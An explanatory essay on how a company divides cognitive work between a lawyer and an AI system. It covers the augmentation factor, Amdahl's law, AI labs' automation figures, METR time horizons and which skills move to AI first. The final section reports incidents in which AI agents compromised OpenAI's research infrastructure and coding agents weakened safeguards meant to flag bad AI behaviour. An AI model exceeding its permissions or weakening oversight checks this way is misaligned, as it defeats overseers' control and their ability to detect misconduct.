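The company's division of work is based on tests of one version of its AI system, one lawyer and last year's contracts. When any of these changes, the division may no longer be right. For example, a rule that sends every clause about data security to the lawyer wastes the lawyer's time once a new model reads those clauses better than the lawyer does. The company has to keep testing whether the lawyer or the AI does each task better, and it can plan better if it knows which skills the AI is likely to take over next.

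### Total work and six levels

Fulbright and Walters describe the change using the pair's total cognitive work, which is the person's work plus the AI system's. Dividing the two parts gives the augmentation factor:

A+ = *W*<sub>AI</sub> / *W*<sub>person</sub>

A+ is below 1 when the person does more of the thinking and above 1 when the AI system does more. It rises without limit as the person's share shrinks toward zero. If the system does all the thinking, the formula divides by zero, and Fulbright and Walters accept that measuring augmentation would then make no sense.

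They also divide the change into six levels.

| Level | Name | Who thinks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No augmentation | The person does all the thinking |
| 1 | Assistive tools | The person, with help from calculators and ordinary software |
| 2 | Low-level cognition | The machine recognises patterns, classifies and handles speech, and the person makes all high-level decisions |
| 3 | High-level cognition | The machine also understands concepts, criticises and converses |
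| 4 | Creative autonomy | The machine creates new things without supervision, inspired by people |
| 5 | Artificial intelligence | The machine does all the thinking |

When Fulbright and Walters first published this model in 2020, they put ordinary software at Level 1 and the latest machine learning at Level 2. These placements match their forecast that machines would take over the lower-order skills before they took over understanding and evaluating.

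The levels combine how advanced the machine's thinking is with how much thinking the person still does, and these don't have to change together. Vara's mammography software recognises patterns, which is Level 2 work, but no radiologist reads the images it reports as clearly normal, which would make it Level 5 for those images. A chatbot that criticises a lawyer's argument does Level 3 work even if the lawyer writes every word of the contract. A company should record the two measures separately for each step, since one job can contain steps at several levels.

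### Why A+ can mislead

Suppose a contract review would take a person 100 minutes. The table shows the AI system's work as the number of minutes a person would have needed to do it.

| AI system's part | Lawyer's part | A+ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 0.25 |
| 80 minutes | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 98 minutes | 2 minutes | 49 |
| 99 minutes | 1 minute | 99 |

A+ rises slowly at first and then steeply. Going from 98 minutes to 99 doubles it, so a one-minute error in timing the lawyer can change A+ more than the shift from 20 minutes to 80 does. The system's share of the work (20%, 80%, 98%, 99%) is much less sensitive to such errors.

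A deeper problem is the lack of an agreed unit of cognitive work. If the system finishes its 99 minutes' worth of work in 30 seconds and the company counts the time the system ran, A+ is 0.5 instead of 99. Counting minutes also gives a minute spent finding a file the same weight as a minute spent deciding whether to sign.

OpenAI has published a figure that works much like A+. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that the figure measures how long agents ran, so it doesn't mean research is going three times as fast. An agent that spends all night on a useless experiment raises it as much as one that makes a discovery.

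Having AI changes which work a company does, so the split would be hard to interpret even with a perfect unit of measurement. A reader raised this problem on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. If comparing contracts becomes cheap, for example, a company might start comparing each new contract with every old one. The system's share of the work would rise, although the lawyer would be doing as much as before.

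### When the human part sets the pace

If the AI system does 90 minutes of the review instantly and the lawyer still needs 10, the review takes 10 minutes. It is only ten times faster, and no improvement to the machine can make it faster than that. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If *h* is the share of the work that stays human and *s* is how many times faster the machine does the rest, then

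speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

| Lawyer's time | AI system's speed on the rest | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 times a person's | 19 minutes | 5.3 times |
| 10 minutes | Instant | 10 minutes | 10 times |
| 10 minutes, plus 5 to check the system's work | Instant | 15 minutes | 6.7 times |
| 5 minutes | Instant | 5 minutes | 20 times |

Once the AI system is fast, the company would gain almost nothing from making it faster. It gains most by shortening the lawyer's part, for instance by having the system show the lawyer the relevant documents.

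A+ is also useful for calculating the highest possible speed-up, which is 1 + A+ if the company counts work in the minutes a person would have needed. With an A+ of 9, the review can become at most ten times faster, and any time spent checking or waiting reduces the actual speed-up.

Anthropic's experience shows that the real speedup can be much smaller than the AI's share of the work suggests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products. Anthropic said this had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. By the formula, making half of a job instant would double its speed.

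Part of the explanation is that writing code is only one part of research. AI also makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code, according to a post on Redwood Research's blog. The post's author guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power is another limit, since an agent that designs ten experiments in a minute still has to wait for chips to run them on.

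*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the overall effect of AI help at Anthropic. METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

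That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR also discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The estimate describes how fast the models improve, which isn't the same as how fast the staff work.

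### How much work has moved

The best figures on work moving from people to AI systems come from the companies that build the systems. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. The table shows three measurements from these companies.

| Measurement | Earlier | Later |
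|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 2 to 4 hours that agents finished unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| OpenAI research tasks of 4 to 8 hours that agents finished unaided | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic weighted each task by the human working time it takes, and Claude provided some of the ratings. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. In one case, Claude found and repaired the fault in a broken data pipeline, tested the repair, then asked an engineer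 whether to put it into use. People had moved to supervising in 26% of the work, but they still had a role in all of it.

The other two rows come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would have taken a person and judge whether the agent succeeded, leaving out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The November report used an updated version of this method. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to delegate only what agents do well, and would understate the improvement if researchers began delegating more ambitious tasks.

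Success also varied by type of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A company that looked only at the average would give agents too little of the monitoring and too much of the coding.

In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, so these figures don't show what agents can do unaided. An agent that needs one correction in six hours still saves a researcher a lot of time, if the researcher can tell when to step in.

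OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This is only weak evidence that people kept the planning, because the amount of text is a poor measure of planning. Somebody can cancel a project in one sentence, while monitoring a training run may fill hundreds of pages.

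Falling demand for human help is a less direct sign that the split is moving, but tracking it doesn't require an AI classifier. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers had apparently begun asking agents instead.

### Delegating and collaborating

Studies of ordinary users give a broader picture, though they cover only one company's products. In early 2025, people used Claude more as a collaborator than as an autonomous helper, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In a later study of about 250,000 conversations, people delegated consequential tasks in more than half, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026).

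These results measure different things, so they don't establish a shift from collaborating to delegating. A person can hand over a consequential task and still discuss every step with the AI. The split also depends on the setting. In data described by eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, nearly eight in ten business interactions were automated, because companies had built Claude directly into their workflows. A company therefore can't infer how its own staff divide the work from data on a chatbot's average user.

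Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to showing who does which part. It analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude's programming tool between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude with each instruction, which suggests that expertise remained useful after Claude had taken over the execution. But the sessions don't show whether Claude could have made the planning decisions itself.

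Anthropic explained in January 2026 that it produces these measures by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, so any blind spot in the model affects the result. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully captured how people use AI. Some of the measured change from year to year may therefore come from new methods.

### The length of tasks

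METR tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and plots how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that the model's "time horizon" is the human working time at which its success rate crosses a chosen level, usually 50%. At that level, a five-hour horizon means that the model succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, not that the model itself works for five hours.

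From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year. By early 2026 it was growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In January, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra made forecasts for 2026. The next month she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software forecasts already looked much too cautious. Over ten weeks the longest horizon had risen from about 5 hours to about 12, according to AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months*.

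METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that progress was still rapid and had become harder to measure. One difficulty is that most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). A test can't show how much better a model has become once the model passes nearly all of it, and timing people on month-long tasks is slow and expensive.

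A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody checks. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Toby Ord in which the horizon at 80% success is about a quarter as long as at 50%. By that rule, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would manage only three-hour tasks at 80%, and far shorter ones at the reliability a company needs for unsupervised work.

METR's and OpenAI's results suggest that AI agents can handle longer tasks on benchmarks than in real work. In early 2026, the best model on METR's tests succeeded at half of the tasks that take an expert about 12 hours. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents finished slightly less than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. The comparison is rough because the two organisations estimated human time differently. A likely reason for the gap is that a test task comes with everything the model needs, while a researcher's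 request may depend on last week's meeting. A company's own results will probably lag behind benchmarks for the same reason.

### Why some skills move before others

The forecast that AI would take over lower-order skills first has not held up well. AI systems now devise new proofs, an example of creating, the highest skill in Bloom's ordering. OpenAI has announced results on long-standing open problems in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory. On 6 October 2026 it released further mathematical results from an internal model, along with formal versions of many of the proofs, which a program can check line by line. The next day it revised 14 of the manuscripts. It also withdrew three others because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it.

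A machine was also doing creative work more than a decade before Fulbright and Walters made their forecast. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes Adam, a laboratory robot of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments to tell them apart, ran the experiments and revised its hypotheses. Adam created and evaluated hypotheses only in this one narrow field.

At least four explanations compete to account for the order in which skills move.

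| Explanation | What machines should do first | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom's ordering | Recall before creating | Factual memory was the strongest ability in the capability profiles | Proofs of open problems |
| Ease of checking | Work that a program can mark | Rapid progress in mathematics and programming | Fluent writing, which no program can mark exactly |
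| Training data | Work that people have recorded in large amounts | Strong language and factual knowledge | High scores on games designed to be unfamiliar |
| Physical demands | Work on a screen | Robots' 12% success rate at household tasks | Large differences within screen work, such as 79% against 25% |

Bloom's ordering ranks skills by how difficult students find them, and there is no strong reason to expect the same ranking for machines. It still matches many people's expectations, though. In *Cognitive Skills in the Age of AI*, Rani, Le and colleagues (2026) asked 17 computing students and four instructors how important various skills had been in 2015 and would be in an AI-rich future. The instructors' average rating for working memory fell from 8.75 to 4.5, while critical thinking rose from 9.5 to 10. The sample is so small that this is only an illustration, and the respondents' expectations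 may be wrong in the same way as the 2020 forecast.

Ease of checking explains the proofs much better. Developers can have a model attempt a problem thousands of times, let a program mark the answers, and train the model to do more of whatever led to the right ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Models planning experiments also performed worse when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores from them, which supports the same explanation.

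Training data matters most before this kind of practice begins. A model learns to write polite letters from millions of examples, even though no program can measure exactly how polite a letter is. Training data also helps explain why so much legal drafting moved to AI early, while unwritten knowledge, such as a regulator's habits, stays with people.

Both explanations also apply to physical work, since text leaves out skills such as gripping a glass, and robots' practice attempts take a long time to collect. Adam could run its own experiments because people had prepared the laboratory around it. Physical work may therefore shift to machines quickly where companies can standardise the surroundings, such as in warehouses, and slowly in people's kitchens.

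Ease of checking and the amount of available data together fit the evidence best, which is a reason to split each skill into parts instead of ranking whole skills. When evaluating a contract, for example, it is easy to check whether the draft leaves out a standard clause, so a company should expect that part to move to AI early. Judging whether the supplier will still be a good partner in five years should move late, because that is hard to check and the company has few past cases to learn from.

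Even the skills that AI systems are slow to take over may eventually move to them. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Matching is an imperfect standard, since the researcher may have been wrong. Asked about ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, people at OpenAI credited humans with them, but said that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

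### What the remaining skills are worth

When machines take over part of a job, the rest can become more or less valuable. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that this depends on which part the machines take. If they take the tasks that need little expertise, the remaining job is more specialised and fewer people can do it, so wages rise and employment falls. If they take the expert tasks, more people can do what is left, so wages fall but employment can grow.

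Autor and Thompson studied about four decades of American data, using the wording of official job descriptions to estimate how much expertise each task needs. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers. The accounting clerks' remaining work became more specialised, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. Inventory clerks were left with less specialised work, and their numbers grew while their wages fell. The same kind of automation can therefore raise pay for one group and lower it for another.

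Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to current AI by working out what would be left of each occupation without the tasks it observes Claude doing. Travel agents would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket purchases and payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations. This is a thought experiment, because employers also add new tasks and may keep people on tasks that AI can do. It shows why the number of tasks AI can do is a poor guide to what happens to workers.

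The evidence on checking makes it less safe to assume that machines will always take the lower-order skills first. That order would tend to make the remaining work more expert, which would reassure people already in the job. But an AI system could instead take over the lawyer's analysis of liability clauses, which colleagues can check against past cases, and leave the lawyer chasing signatures. The company might then save money by hiring somebody without legal training for the remaining steps, but it could lose those savings if the system misread a clause and nobody noticed.

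### Signs that a split should be redrawn

A company can't retest every step each week, but it can watch for events that make the old results doubtful.

| Sign | What may have changed | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model, or the company changes the system's tools or instructions | What the system can do | Repeat the old test and add new clauses |
| Most of the lawyer's corrections turn out to be wrong | The check has begun to lower accuracy | Let the lawyer overrule the system only by naming a fact it lacked |
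| Finished drafts wait days for approval | The human part sets the pace | See which approvals a sample check could replace |
| The lawyer hasn't changed an answer in months | The system is very good, or the lawyer has stopped reading | Test the lawyer on clauses with known mistakes |
| More clauses refer to other documents | The mix of cases | Recalculate the results for each type of clause |
| The lawyer scores worse without the system | Unaided skill | Give the lawyer more practice |
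| The system does something nobody authorised | The risk of letting it act | Withdraw the permission, then investigate |

A small sample can easily produce a false alarm. Suppose 8 of the lawyer's last 12 corrections were wrong. If right and wrong corrections were equally likely, a result at least that bad would occur about one time in five. With 26 wrong out of 40, it would occur only about one time in 25, and the company would have a much better reason to change the rule. But a single unauthorised email to a supplier is enough to act on, because the company can restore the permission later.

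Redrawing the split also takes time. If moving a step to the AI system takes 20 hours of testing and training and saves the lawyer 10 hours a year, it takes two years to recover the hours spent. A new model may arrive long before then and require another test. When the savings are small, the company does better to skip some releases and retest when the likely gain is large.

Work can also move back to people. On 20 July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used to train its models, then restored it with more restrictions. It paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In October the company reported that two coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI, according to EconoTimes. For a law office, taking work back might mean that the lawyer goes back to sending every supplier email for a month.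 The office can do that at short notice only if it has kept the standard wording, supplier contacts and checklist somewhere the lawyer can reach without the AI system.
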